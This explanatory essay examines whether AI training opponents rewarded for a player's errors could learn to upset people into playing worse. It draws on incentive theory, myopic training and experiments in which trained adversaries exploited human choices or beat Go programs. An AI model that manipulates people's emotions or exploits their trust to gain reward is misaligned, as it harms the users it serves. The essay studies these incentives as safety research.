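# Tilt, frustration and demoralisation as a way for error-seeking opponents to earn reward

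## Opponents rewarded for a player's errors, and the emotional states that cause errors

An error-seeking opponent is a person or program rewarded for the other player's errors, regardless of who wins. Ordinary opponents seek mistakes only as a means to a better result. Someone building a training partner may want to reward errors directly, for example by giving a chess program a point each time its pupil blunders. The program can earn points by steering the game into positions the pupil does not understand, and a coach can then see from the record what to teach next. It can also earn the same point per blunder by wearing the pupil down. Long games, cramped positions and hopes raised and then dashed can lead the pupil to misplay positions that gave no trouble an hour before.

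There is evidence for the separate parts of the second route. For instance, poker players and video gamers report playing worse when upset. But there seems to be no study in which a machine trained on human errors learned to provoke people emotionally. The claim that one could is an inference from how the reward works and how upset players behave.

### Rewards for winning and rewards for errors

Chess makes the difference between the two rewards easy to write down. Lichess, a free chess site that grades its users' games by computer, points out on its page about accuracy that, from an engine's standpoint, no move can improve the mover's winning chances. The best move keeps them where they were and a worse move lowers them. Over a whole game, then, the trainer's winning chances change by

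(chances the pupil gave away) − (chances the trainer gave away).

A reward for winning depends on both the pupil's errors and the trainer's, while a reward for the pupil's errors ignores the trainer's own bad moves. Suppose that in an even game the pupil blunders and lowers their chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and the trainer then restores it with a weak move. The same exchange happens again, and then the pupil makes a third blunder of the same size. The trainer's chance of winning is now 25 points higher than at the start, but a trainer rewarded for the size of each blunder has collected 75 points and keeps them even if it loses the game.

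An opponent that plays to win can also end up seeking errors if it starts far enough behind. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural-network engine, run bots that begin the game with a piece missing. According to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), the developers tuned a network for this handicap on games between Leela and an engine that emulated strong human play. Starting without a knight, the tuned network scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. A side that starts a knight down should lose against correct play, so the network's wins depended on Lenderman's mistakes.

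Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes how the bot avoids exchanges, even when that means retreating a knight to a worse square, and picks pawn structures that few people have practised. The post recommends that human players who are behind also keep their opponents uncomfortable. It means discomfort on the board, such as an exposed king, and has no evidence on how opponents feel. Bram Cohen, one of the bot's opponents, writes in *How To Use AI To Get Better At Chess* that he struggles to beat it even with two extra rooks. He calls losing to it humiliating, but he also thinks it teaches principled chess. This is one man's account of an opponent that plays to win.

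One reason to drop the second term on purpose is diagnosis. A strong engine that plays to win makes a poor examiner because it soon gets far ahead, and in a lopsided game most of the pupil's remaining moves hardly affect the result. A trainer that is rewarded for errors has a reason to keep setting problems. The errors it collects can be informative, since many human blunders follow a pattern. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, present nine networks trained on games between people, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. Maia is a learner model, which is fitted to human play, predicts a person's next action and can stand in for people during training. When a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Its makers suggest using it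 to separate a player's predictable blunders from the more random ones, because a predictable mistake that recurs shows the player what to work on.

A second reason is practice, since positions that expose a weakness are also good exercises for correcting it. A third is stress-testing, because people who rely on a player or a program want to find its failures before a real adversary does.

### What counts as an error

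An error is a choice measurably worse than the best one available. The strictest standard in chess comes from *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), which counts a move as a blunder if it gives up a forced win or a forced draw. Nobody can compute this for most positions, so the paper uses tablebases, which are complete solutions of endings with only a few pieces left.

Everywhere else the judge is an engine's estimate. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Lichess converts the score into a chance of winning with a curve that it fitted to real games. The formula simplifies to

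Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

On Lichess's curve, a move that loses 300 centipawns lowers a player's win probability from 50% to about 25% in a level position, but only from about 96% to 90% when the player is 900 centipawns ahead. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the paper behind Maia, labels a move a blunder if it lowers the player's win probability by at least 10 percentage points, so by these figures only the first move is a blunder. The paper also describes models trained on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves to predict whether a person's next move would be a blunder, either from the position alone or with the players' ratings and remaining time added. An error-seeking trainer could use such a predictor to steer a player into positions where a blunder is likely.

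All these numbers measure how much a mistake hurt the player's position. Stockfish cannot measure how hard the better move was to find, as Lichess warns its users, and its score does not reflect the player's emotional state.

Poker needs a second kind of error because good play there involves some randomness. A player who always bets strong hands and never bets weak ones reveals how strong each hand is. The standard for perfect play is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) use this standard in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* to distinguish two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that equilibrium play never uses and that loses value against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is taking an equilibrium action too often or too rarely.

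Their example is rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to throw each item a third of the time at random. Every throw has an expected value of zero against an opponent who does this, so a player can make frequency mistakes but not expected-value mistakes. Someone who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, still breaks even against the random opponent. But if the opponent notices the pattern and always throws paper, that player loses half the rounds and wins a quarter, losing an average of a quarter of a stake per round. The opponent takes a risk by always throwing paper, since it loses to scissors.

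The distinction between expected-value and frequency mistakes matters for a trainer's reward. A judge can identify an expected-value mistake from a single decision, but a frequency mistake shows up only over many decisions, because no single throw of rock is wrong in rock-paper-scissors. An opponent that plays at equilibrium also doesn't punish frequency mistakes. Provost and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own benchmark, which tests language models against a near-equilibrium poker program. The best scorer, GPT-5.3, reraised only with its very best opening hands and called with almost all the rest, a habit that a clever opponent could read. The program does not adjust to individual opponents, so the benchmark measures only expected-value mistakes. This is a practical reason to use an opponent that looks for errors, and the paper names opponent modelling as future work.

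Bad outcomes may also cause frequency mistakes. In *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016) had people play a computer that followed the equilibrium strategy. Players were more likely to change their throw after a loss or a draw, and after a loss they tended to change it in one direction, such as from rock to scissors. This habit did not hurt their expected results against that computer, but it would have against one that exploited it. The pattern of throws alone cannot show whether emotion caused the habit.

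### Tilt, frustration and demoralisation

Poker players use "tilt" to mean a spell of bad decisions caused by losing control to negative emotion. Cregan, Toth and Campbell (2024), in *Playing for keeps or just playing with emotion?*, trace the term to pinball, where a frustrated player would shake the machine, see the word "tilt" appear and lose the game. *Tilt in Online Poker* (Moreau, Chauchard and colleagues, 2020) lists triggers including an improbable sudden loss, a long series of small ones, and tiredness. *Sleep or Play Online Poker?* adds intimidation by other players, so an opponent's conduct can also be a trigger, including trash talk (insults or boasts aimed at a rival during competition).

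The typical signs of tilt are faster and riskier play. Moreau and colleagues give this description of it: "I click faster and hit the keyboard harder." Speed is a less certain sign than it looks, because people who only slow down after wins would seem hurried the rest of the time. *Post-loss speeding or post-win slowing?* examines whether people do this or really speed up after losses.

*Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) reviews a century of research on frustration, classically defined as the negative emotion set off by the unexpected omission, reduction, delay or inaccessibility of a reward. In a 1928 experiment, monkeys that expected a banana but found lettuce refused the lettuce, which they would otherwise accept. Because the definition depends on expectation, it fits a pupil who comes within one move of a first win and misses it better than a novice who loses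 to a grandmaster and was never counting on a win. People also report more frustration when the obstacle appears close to the reward.

A frustrated player does not necessarily play badly. In *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, Mármol Contreras, Sanchez Rivas and colleagues (2026) describe a two-phase pattern. When effort is blocked, it first increases, with quicker and more forceful responses, then declines if the block persists. Most of their hypothesis about addiction is untested, but they rate this pattern as its best-supported part. A frustrated chess player may therefore think harder and find the right move.

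Demoralisation is a loss of belief that effort will help, and in competition it shows as trying less or quitting. The clinical term is broader. *Modeling of demoralization in breast cancer* recounts that the psychiatrist Frank introduced it for a loss of spirit or courage, and that clinicians now apply it to distress combined with a sense of one's own incapacity. *The effect of forced even pacing and an opponent on end‐spurt behaviour*, a study of swimmers, cites earlier findings that athletes who are losing a head-to-head race give up on winning and settle for a lesser goal, such as finishing. Economists describe a similar pattern, the discouragement effect, in which a competitor tries less when the rival performs more strongly. But reduced effort does not prove low spirits. An underdog who sees almost no chance of winning, like those in *Risk-taking, loss aversion, and performance feedback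 in dynamic and heterogeneous tournaments*, may have decided that trying harder is not worth it.

Tilt, frustration and demoralisation can lead players to respond differently to the same bad position. A player on tilt might rush a piece towards the enemy king within seconds, while a frustrated player might try the blocked plan again with more effort. A demoralised player might make the first legal move they see, or resign. These states can also overlap, and Moreau and colleagues list frustration as both a cause and a characteristic of tilt.

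### The same player, the same position, a settled state

An engine gives a blunder the same score whatever caused it. If the player would have made the same error in the same position in a settled state, it is a skill-revealing error; otherwise, it is an emotionally induced error. A settled state is the player's ordinary emotional condition, including their usual nerves and lapses.

A simple king-and-pawn ending shows an error caused by missing skill. The pupil has only a king, which stands directly in front of an enemy centre pawn two squares short of promotion, with the enemy king directly behind the pawn. If it is the pupil's move, stepping straight back draws and stepping back to either side loses. A pupil who steps to the side because they never learned this will make the same mistake whatever their emotional state.

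Emotion can cause a poker player to misplay a weak hand they routinely fold. After losing a large pot to an improbable last card, they get that hand on the next deal and bet all their chips.

Many errors fall between the two. Suppose another pupil half-knows the ending, and gets it wrong three times in ten when settled and six times in ten after a string of losses. When this pupil errs while upset, the test gives no clear yes or no. If being upset never prevents a mistake, half of those errors would have happened anyway. An evaluator could fairly attribute each one partly to a gap in knowledge and partly to a loss of composure.

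For two positions to count as the "same position", the clock should match as well as the pieces, so that only the emotional state differs. *Otter* (2026), which presents a model of human chess, notes that blunder rates spike under clock pressure and that a player who has just blundered thinks differently from one who is slowly building an advantage. The comparison should also take each decision separately. A player on tilt may sacrifice a knight for nothing, land in a confusing position and make another mistake there. The sacrifice is emotionally induced, but the later mistake may well be skill-revealing if the player would have been just as lost in that position when settled.

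Cregan and colleagues describe choking as underperformance under pressure by someone with the skill and motivation to do well. It counts as emotional if the player is ordinarily free of that pressure, but for someone who feels it in every game, the pressure is part of the baseline.

*Ailed* (2026), another chess project, criticises existing models of human play for predicting the typical move at a given level without explaining why a player departs from their own baseline as a game goes on. The test concerns that departure, which nobody can observe directly. A player first meets a position in one state of mind and would remember it if they met it again in another, so any verdict on a particular blunder is an estimate.

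## Why a reward for errors can favour upsetting the player

A simple model shows when an error-seeking opponent would do better to upset the player than to rely on hard positions alone.

### A model in which mood carries over

Suppose the chance of an error at each decision depends on the difficulty of the position, the player's skill and the player's emotional state:

chance of error = p(difficulty, skill, emotional state).

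Difficulty can change completely from one move to the next, while skill hardly changes within a game. The emotional state carries over from move to move, but the opponent and the course of the game can shift it:

next emotional state = g(current emotional state, opponent's action, events in the game).

The opponent's expected score is the sum of the player's chances of error across all their decisions. One action can therefore raise the score immediately, by making the current position hard, and again later, by leaving the player in a state where they misplay easier positions. In this model, provoking a player means acting for the sake of that later effect.

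Provocation can earn the opponent reward only if the player's emotional state persists, the opponent can affect it, and the reward ignores the cause of an error. Anger that faded before the next move would not cause later errors. Similarly, a simulated player that predicted each move from the position alone would not represent a lasting mood, so an opponent trained only against it would have no chance to learn provocation.

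How much the opponent can affect the player's emotional state depends on the game. A silent chess program has only its moves and its use of the clock, while an opponent in a game with a chat window can also send messages. Human competitors already try to influence each other in this way. *Toward a Theory of Emotions in Competitive Sports* cites athletes who report displaying emotion on purpose to gain a psychological advantage.

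The last condition holds for any trainer that gets a point for each blunder but no information about why it happened. Upsetting players must also make them err more, which is not guaranteed, since frustration can make people try harder at first.

### An invented example with 40 decisions

The numbers in this example are invented. A settled player faces 40 decisions and has a 0.10 chance of an error at each, so an opponent that leaves them settled can expect 4.0 errors.

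Another opponent uses the first five decisions to provoke the player, perhaps by shuffling its pieces back and forth and using up its clock before each move. These moves are easy to answer, so the player's chance of an error falls to 0.05 per decision, or 0.25 expected errors over the five. But the player is now on tilt, and errs with a chance of 0.18 at each of the remaining 35 decisions. That adds 6.30 expected errors, for a total of 6.55. The opponent has given up 0.25 expected errors in the first five decisions and gained 2.8 in the rest.

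If the player gets fed up and quits after 15 decisions on tilt, the opponent's expected total is 0.25 + 15 × 0.18 = 2.95 errors, fewer than if it had left the player alone. The player would have to stay for 21 decisions after the provocation for the opponent to break even.

The result depends less on the strength of the tilt. If the player stays to the end, tilt only has to raise the chance of an error from 0.10 to just over 0.107 for provocation to produce more errors than normal play. If the player instead concentrates harder and the chance falls to 0.08, the opponent gets 3.05 errors, fewer than normal play would have produced.

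The tilt does not have to last the whole game either. If the extra 0.08 shrinks by a tenth at each decision as the player calms down, the opponent still expects about 4.5 errors. The extra errors make up for what the opponent gives up by provoking the player as long as at least 68% of the effect remains from one decision to the next, so the tilt could halve in under two decisions. With these numbers, a player who quits is a bigger threat to the opponent's plan than one who calms down.

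### Counting errors or averaging them

A designer might reward the total number of errors or the number per decision. The rate per decision seems fairer when games differ in length, but it changes how quitting affects the reward.

| What happens | Decisions | Expected errors | Errors per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player stays settled | 40 | 4.00 | 0.100 |
| Player goes on tilt and plays on | 40 | 6.55 | 0.164 |
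| Player goes on tilt and quits | 20 | 2.95 | 0.148 |

An opponent rewarded for the total number of errors does worst when the player quits. If the reward is instead the average number of errors per decision, the opponent still earns more by upsetting a player who then quits than by leaving the player settled (0.148 compared with 0.10). The average favours provocation even if the player makes only four decisions on tilt before quitting, while the total favours it only if the player makes at least 21.

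Here, a provoked player who stays still brings the opponent more reward than one who leaves, so a reward based on the average error rate does not favour quitting for its own sake. It can when players differ in skill. Suppose two players each face 40 decisions, and one errs 5% of the time and the other 15%. Their average error rate is 10%. If the opponent drives the better player away before the first move, the average rises to 15%, even though nobody has played any worse and the number of errors falls from eight to six.

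*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same problem in content recommenders. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by driving away users whose clicks are harder to predict.

Rewarding the number of errors protects against this only if no new player replaces one who quits. On a busy site, another player may sit down at once. Two players who each go on tilt and quit after 20 decisions would give the opponent 5.90 errors in 40 decisions, compared with the 4.0 it could expect from one settled player. A trainer with a steady supply of new players therefore has much the same reason to provoke them under either reward.

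### When an opponent has an incentive to control the player's state

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a general test for whether a decision-maker could gain by influencing something. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each cause to its effects and some points stand for the decision and the reward. An incentive to control a variable is possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to that variable and on to the reward. For an error-seeking opponent, one such chain is

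opponent's action → player's emotional state → error → reward.

The player's mood on arrival also affects the errors. The opponent would benefit from choosing that mood but has no way to influence it. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the mood has "value of control", but the opponent has no "instrumental control incentive" over it, because the second term covers only what the decision-maker can influence.

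The formal definition uses a thought experiment in which the opponent still takes its best action, but the player's mood is what it would have been after some other action. If this changes the expected number of errors for every best way of playing, the opponent has a control incentive on mood. The definition excludes side effects, which are effects on mood that play no part in earning the reward.

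Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a recommender that earns reward from clicks. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could earn more reward by showing posts that make users emotional. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) uses a similar diagram to argue that a recommender could earn more reward by changing users' opinions so that they engage more later.

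The test complicates any claim that error-seeking opponents are special. An opponent that plays to win also benefits when the player blunders, so its diagram also contains a chain from the player's mood to its reward. But wasting five moves on provocation could lose the game for an opponent that wants to win, while an error-seeking opponent gives up only a few chances to collect errors. The error-seeking opponent also continues to earn reward from the player's mistakes after the result is beyond doubt.

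Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot show which incentives are stronger. The diagrams also don't show whether an opponent gains more by upsetting the player or by calming them. If upset players usually quit after a few moves, an opponent rewarded for the number of errors has reason to keep them calm.

Their test covers a single decision, but a game involves many. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the diagrams over time and divide the world at each step into a robust part and a delicate part. The delicate part is easy to manipulate deliberately, and it is hard to write a reward for it. In a chess game, the pieces and the clock would be robust and the player's emotional state would be delicate. Both parts carry over to the next step and affect each other.

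Leaving the delicate part, here the player's emotional state, out of the reward therefore does not protect it. A reward based only on errors can still favour angering the player, because anger affects the player's errors. Farquhar and colleagues instead propose training an agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part.

An incentive can also exist without any learner acting on it. Krueger and colleagues distinguish incentives that are present, meaning that the behaviour would raise the score, from those that a learner would come to act on with enough training. A learner may still fail to adopt the behaviour because it is too hard to discover or because another behaviour earns more reward. Upsetting people may be harder to learn than finding positions they do not understand.

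### How far ahead the opponent looks

Provocation costs points first and earns them back later. Whether an opponent learns it therefore depends on how much the training method values later rewards. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the usual goal is to maximise

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + ...

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0, the opponent in the invented example always plays a normal move, because the expected number of errors is 0.10 after a normal move and 0.05 after a provoking one. Provoking the player becomes worthwhile only when γ is above about 0.83.

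In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose setting γ to 0 to stop programs from learning harmful plans that take several steps. They prove that a program trained this way has a control incentive over the current state and reward but none over later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates incentives over all of them. The proof does not cover harm done within one step. For example, a game might let the opponent send a taunt while the player has five seconds left to move. If the taunt causes a mistake on that move, the opponent earns the reward immediately, whatever the value of γ.

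Setting γ to 0 also makes the program a worse trainer. To find out whether a pupil understands a certain ending, it may first have to exchange pieces for ten quiet moves. Like a provocation, this plan gives up reward now to get errors later, so a program with γ at 0 has no reason to do either. *MONA* restores some foresight by having an overseer score each action for how useful it seems for the future, without waiting for the outcome. For a chess trainer, the overseer could be a coach who approves of the exchanges but not the stalling.

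A program that maximises only its next reward can still plan ahead if that reward is a forecast. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines recommenders that choose one item at a time by its predicted effect on a long-term measure, and shows that, under mild assumptions, this is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. Similarly, a trainer scored after each move on the errors the player was expected to make in the rest of the game would choose each move for its effect on all the play that followed. According to the paper, nobody has yet studied how much short-sighted training limits such influence on people in practice.

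Selection between programs can also favour patience. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a toy game where cooperating loses half a point now and gains a whole point in the next round. Simple learners with γ at 0 almost never cooperated, as intended. The researchers then trained groups of learners side by side, regularly replacing the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. In large groups, cooperation became common even though each learner still valued only its next reward, because learners that happened to cooperate collected more points and were copied.

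Another of their tests used no selection, only Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, with γ again at 0. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it tended to receive the benefits of past cooperation while cooperating again, which led it to overrate cooperation.

The toy game involved no people or emotions, but its trade-off resembles the one in provoking a player. A company might build twenty short-sighted trainers with small random differences and keep whichever collects the most errors in a month. If one of them happens to stall in a way that annoys people, the company may unknowingly select it for that reason.

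Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the game after every step, so that another learner benefited from its investment. This greatly reduced cooperation in the toy game but did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

### A chess engine with a simulated psyche

The model above does not specify how mood changes or how much it affects play. *Ailed*, from March 2026, specifies both for a chess engine whose play gets worse under simulated stress. The engine takes the role of the player, so its behaviour shows what an error-seeking opponent could exploit.

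Its psyche is a single number from −100, for stress, to +100, for overconfidence. After each move the program rates the board on material, king safety, mobility, control of the centre and pieces under attack. It adds up the weighted ratings, subtracts 50 if the engine is in check, and turns the total into a target:

target = 100 × tanh(total / 50).

The tanh function keeps the target between −100 and +100. Each update then moves the psyche towards the target by up to 18% of the gap in the middlegame, and by much less in the opening and endgame. If the engine is a knight down and everything else is level, the total is −30 and the target is about −54. One middlegame update would then lower a neutral psyche to about −10.

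The psyche affects how the engine chooses among the moves that a neural network expects a human to play. Under stress, the engine considers less likely moves and evens out the probabilities. At a psyche of −100, the evening-out turns an 80–20 preference between two moves into 67–33. The engine is then more likely to play a poor move and lose material, which lowers the psyche further and leads to more poor moves. The author compares this feedback loop to tilt.

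Two rules limit the loop. A clamp stops the psyche from falling below −100, and between sessions the psyche decays towards zero by a fifth each day, so it takes four days to shrink to less than half its size. It does not decay during a game, when it recovers only if the position improves.

To test the effect, the author started games with the psyche forced to −80, 0 or +80 and then let it change with the position. Each condition had 667 games against Maia2, a successor to Maia, set to play like someone rated 1100. The engine used either its own small network or Maia2's predictions. The measure was how often it chose the network's likeliest move:

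| Source of predictions | Starting at −80 | Starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ailed's own network | 37.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia2 | 41.2% | 51.8% |

When the engine used Maia2's predictions with the psyche system switched off, its agreement with the likeliest move was about 56%. The system therefore makes the engine stray from that move even when it starts neutral, and stress lowers agreement by roughly another 10 percentage points. Stress also reduced the engine's score with Maia2's predictions, from 44.4% of the available points when it started neutral to 30.1% when it started stressed. With its own weaker network, the engine scored under 10% in both conditions.

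A move that differs from the most likely human move is not necessarily an error, because the most likely move may itself be bad. By Stockfish's evaluation, the engine lost an average of 66.8 centipawns per move in stressed positions and 61.3 in neutral ones, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

Human players rated around 1100 showed a larger gap, losing 96.8 centipawns in positions that the formula classes as stressed and 76.8 in neutral ones. But the formula uses only the board position. A player who has lost a rook faces a harder position and may also be upset, and these figures cannot separate the two effects. The author attributes the gap to harder positions and says he has not validated the psyche model against people.

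Ailed meets two of the three conditions for provocation, since its psyche persists and its opponent can lower it. The third concerns the opponent's reward, and the opponent in these games, Maia2, was not learning from any reward. It played the move it rated most likely.

Someone could train an error-seeking opponent against Ailed fairly easily. In Ailed's mood formula, a check takes 50 off the total, as much as losing a rook does, so the opponent might learn to provoke it with checks that have little chess value. This would be a useful test of whether training finds such a strategy at all, although the opponent would be exploiting a mood that a programmer had written into the rules.

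## Experiments in which a machine was trained to make people err

Researchers can fit a simulated player to records of real people, rather than write rules for its mood as Ailed's author did, then train an opponent against it and test that opponent on new people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this for three simple tasks in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. In one task, the opponent earned reward for people's errors, and this seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing an error-seeking opponent on humans. People made nearly a quarter more errors against it, although it could change only the order in which two shapes appeared.

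### From recorded play to a trained adversary

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than human volunteers can supply, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained their opponents, which they called adversaries, against a learner model instead. For one task, they compared adversaries after between 100,000 and 900,000 training steps.

To build it, they collected records of people doing the task with no adversary present and fitted a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. On each trial the network takes in the person's last action, the reward that followed and whatever is now on the screen. It then updates its memory and gives a probability for each possible next action. Training reduces the sum, over all trials and all people, of

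−log(probability given to the action the person took).

A trial on which the network gave the person's actual choice a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to this sum. A trial on which it gave 10% adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. Dezfouli and colleagues used networks with a memory of only 8 numbers for the task that rewarded errors, and 10 and 3 for the other two tasks.

They then froze the learner model and trained the adversary against it to earn the most reward over the whole task, so the adversary could give up reward on one trial to collect more later. The adversary also had to keep to a budget, because some of the tasks would otherwise be trivial. For example, it could easily make people prefer the left button by rewarding them only for pressing left.

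Finally, the researchers recruited new people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. In two of the tasks, the learner model kept running during the test. It no longer made choices, but it updated its memory from each person's real choices, and the adversary used that memory to decide what to do next. In the task that rewarded the adversary for errors, the adversary had no access to the person's responses.

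### An adversary rewarded for errors

That task is called go/no-go. People see 350 shapes, one at a time. They must press the space bar for a "go" shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing for a "no-go" shape, such as a blue triangle. Only 35 of the shapes are no-go shapes. When go shapes are this frequent, people tend to develop a fast, automatic response that is hard to hold back, according to *Conditional generative adversarial networks applied to EEG data*. The typical error is a press that the person knows is wrong.

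The adversary chose whether each shape would be go or no-go, and it earned reward for every wrong press and every missed press. The budget fixed the number of each shape. The adversary's only inputs were the trial number and how many of each shape it had already used, so it learned a schedule with some randomness.

The learner model was trained on data from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. Over 350 trials, the 139 new people who saw the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for random order (P < 0.001). Dezfouli and colleagues concede that this difference may seem modest, but argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a simple task.

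The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers collected the random-order data first, so part of the difference could reflect who signed up each time. They also excluded everyone who made 32 or more errors, in both conditions. If the adversary's order pushed some people to that limit, excluding them made the effect look smaller than it was.

The adversary spread the no-go shapes across the task but put more of them towards the end. In the random-order data, people became more likely to press wrongly at a no-go shape as the task went on, so later ones earned the adversary more reward on average. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a wrong press is 20% in the first half and 30% in the second. Splitting the 35 no-go shapes evenly gives 8.75 expected errors. Moving ten of them from the first half to the second gives 9.75, even if the chance of a wrong press in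 each half stays the same.

Much of the adversary's gain could have come from exploiting a decline that would have happened anyway. But it could not simply save all 35 for the last few minutes because, as the researchers point out, people would then have had to stay alert only briefly and would probably have made fewer mistakes. The best timing therefore depends on how earlier shapes affect later attention. Those shapes have a lasting effect on the player's state, as provocation would, but they affect alertness rather than anger.

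Nobody measured emotion or fatigue, so the reason for the late errors is unknown. People may have been tired, bored or irritated by a dull job, or the habit of pressing may have grown stronger. Asking them at intervals how they felt would have helped to distinguish these causes. By the settled-state test, a late slip is emotionally induced only if something like irritation caused it. Otherwise it is skill-revealing and exposes a weakness in attention, since the person knew the rule.

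The lack of feedback also limited what this adversary could learn. Someone who has just pressed by mistake may be annoyed with themselves, and another no-go shape straight afterwards might catch them again, but an opponent would need to know about the first mistake to time that shape. In the go/no-go task, the adversary learned only from the responses of the earlier 770 people, although a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, described a machine that gained insights from participants' responses as they played.

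### Adversaries that gave something up to gain more later

In the other two tasks, the adversary could follow each person's choices, but it was not rewarded for their errors. In the first, a bandit task, people chose between a left and a right square 100 times and saw a smiling face if the choice was rewarded or a sad face if it was not. The adversary earned reward whenever they chose a target square picked in advance. Before each choice, it decided which squares would give a reward, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task.

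The 157 people tested chose the target on 70% of trials, although equal payments for the two squares might suggest 50%. Simulations showed that the adversary first paid steadily for the target until the simulated player had settled on it. It then assigned payments to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, which used up the budget without the player noticing. If the player chose the other square, the adversary briefly paid for the target more often.

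From what people had seen, the target was the better square, so choosing it was not really an error. After the steady start, the adversary rewarded choices of the target only occasionally, to save rewards for later. This tactic is relevant to frustration because the unexpected omission of a reward is the classic trigger of frustration in the research that Green and colleagues review. It is unknown whether anyone in this experiment felt frustrated, and the adversary would not have benefited from frustrating people so much that they switched squares.

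The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round a person received 20 units and could send some of them to the adversary. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the adversary chose how much of it to return. One adversary, rewarded for its own earnings, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more from its 209 investors than a player that repaid at random.

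Like the provoking opponent in the incentive model, this adversary gave up some reward early to gain more later. But it had an incentive not to anger people, because an investor who feels cheated can send less in the next round. The last round was the only one in which anger would come too late to reduce what the investor sent.

For this game, Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary that received the most reward when both sides ended with equal earnings. With 155 new people, it produced a smaller gap in earnings than either the selfish adversary or random repayment. The training method was the same, so the reward determined whether the adversary exploited people's trust or cooperated with them.

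### When the simulated player is wrong

The researchers trained all four adversaries on simulated people before testing them on real people, so the adversaries' success depends on how well the simulation matches the real people. Dezfouli and colleagues tested this by swapping the bandit adversaries, and each lost most of its effect against the model it had not been trained on. The adversary trained on the model of human players got that model to choose the target on 76.4% of trials, but got a model of a simple Q-learning program to do so on only 55.2%. The adversary trained on the Q-learning model reached about 74% against that model and 58.1% against the human one.

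The paper also acknowledges that the learner model, which was fitted to ordinary play, may predict poorly when an adversary creates situations that never came up in that play. The networks were kept small to reduce this problem, called extrapolation error.

Earlier experiments trained programs to exploit such gaps in other programs. Adam Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), trained simulated stick figures to beat others at contests such as taking penalty kicks and wrestling. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes a goalkeeper that drops to the ground and wiggles its legs, after which the striker stamps about and falls over. The adversaries needed less than 3% of the training time their victims had. They won because seeing them pushed the victim's network into states outside its normal range, and victims that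 could not see them played far better.

The striker's network fails because it has never encountered such behaviour before. The failure looks a little like tilt, since a competent player performs badly against an opponent that is hardly playing, but it doesn't require any emotion to carry over from one moment to the next.

Strong players have this weakness too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that defeats KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, and one of the paper's authors learned to carry it out by hand. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tried three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

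A learner model is also a neural network with fixed weights, so an error-seeking trainer could find sequences that cause errors in the model but not in people. Tests on people can reveal this problem. In the bandit task, the adversary did better against the model (76.4%) than against people (70%). The paper suggests that the two groups of people may have differed, but extrapolation error could also account for some of the gap.

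If nobody in the records was ever upset, the learner model would have no examples of upset play and would probably predict settled play whatever the adversary did. In the earlier invented example with 40 decisions, five provoking moves would appear to lower the expected number of errors from 4.0 to 3.75, because the simulation would leave out the later errors made on tilt. The adversary would therefore learn not to provoke, even if provocation worked on real people.

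The network could also predict too high a chance of error. Stalling for five moves might be so unusual that the network's output is little better than a guess, and if that guess happened to be high, the adversary would learn to stall. Stalling might then irritate real players, but the adversary would have learned it from a fault in the model, not from anything in the data about emotion.

People who lost patience and pressed at random would have been among the most likely to make more than 32 errors. Excluding everyone who exceeded that limit may therefore have removed the play from which an adversary could learn about demoralisation or anger. The rule was a sensible way to screen out people who were not doing the task, but an experiment on tilt would have to keep them.

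If players often play worse for several moves after a painful loss, a network with memory can learn the pattern from their choices alone, without emotion labels, provided its memory lasts long enough and the records contain enough painful losses. Such networks can also be fitted to particular groups. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, used data from 67 people with unipolar or bipolar depression and 34 healthy people doing a bandit task. Such data could help a model tell people apart, but tilt is a change within one person, so a model of it needs play from before and after the change.

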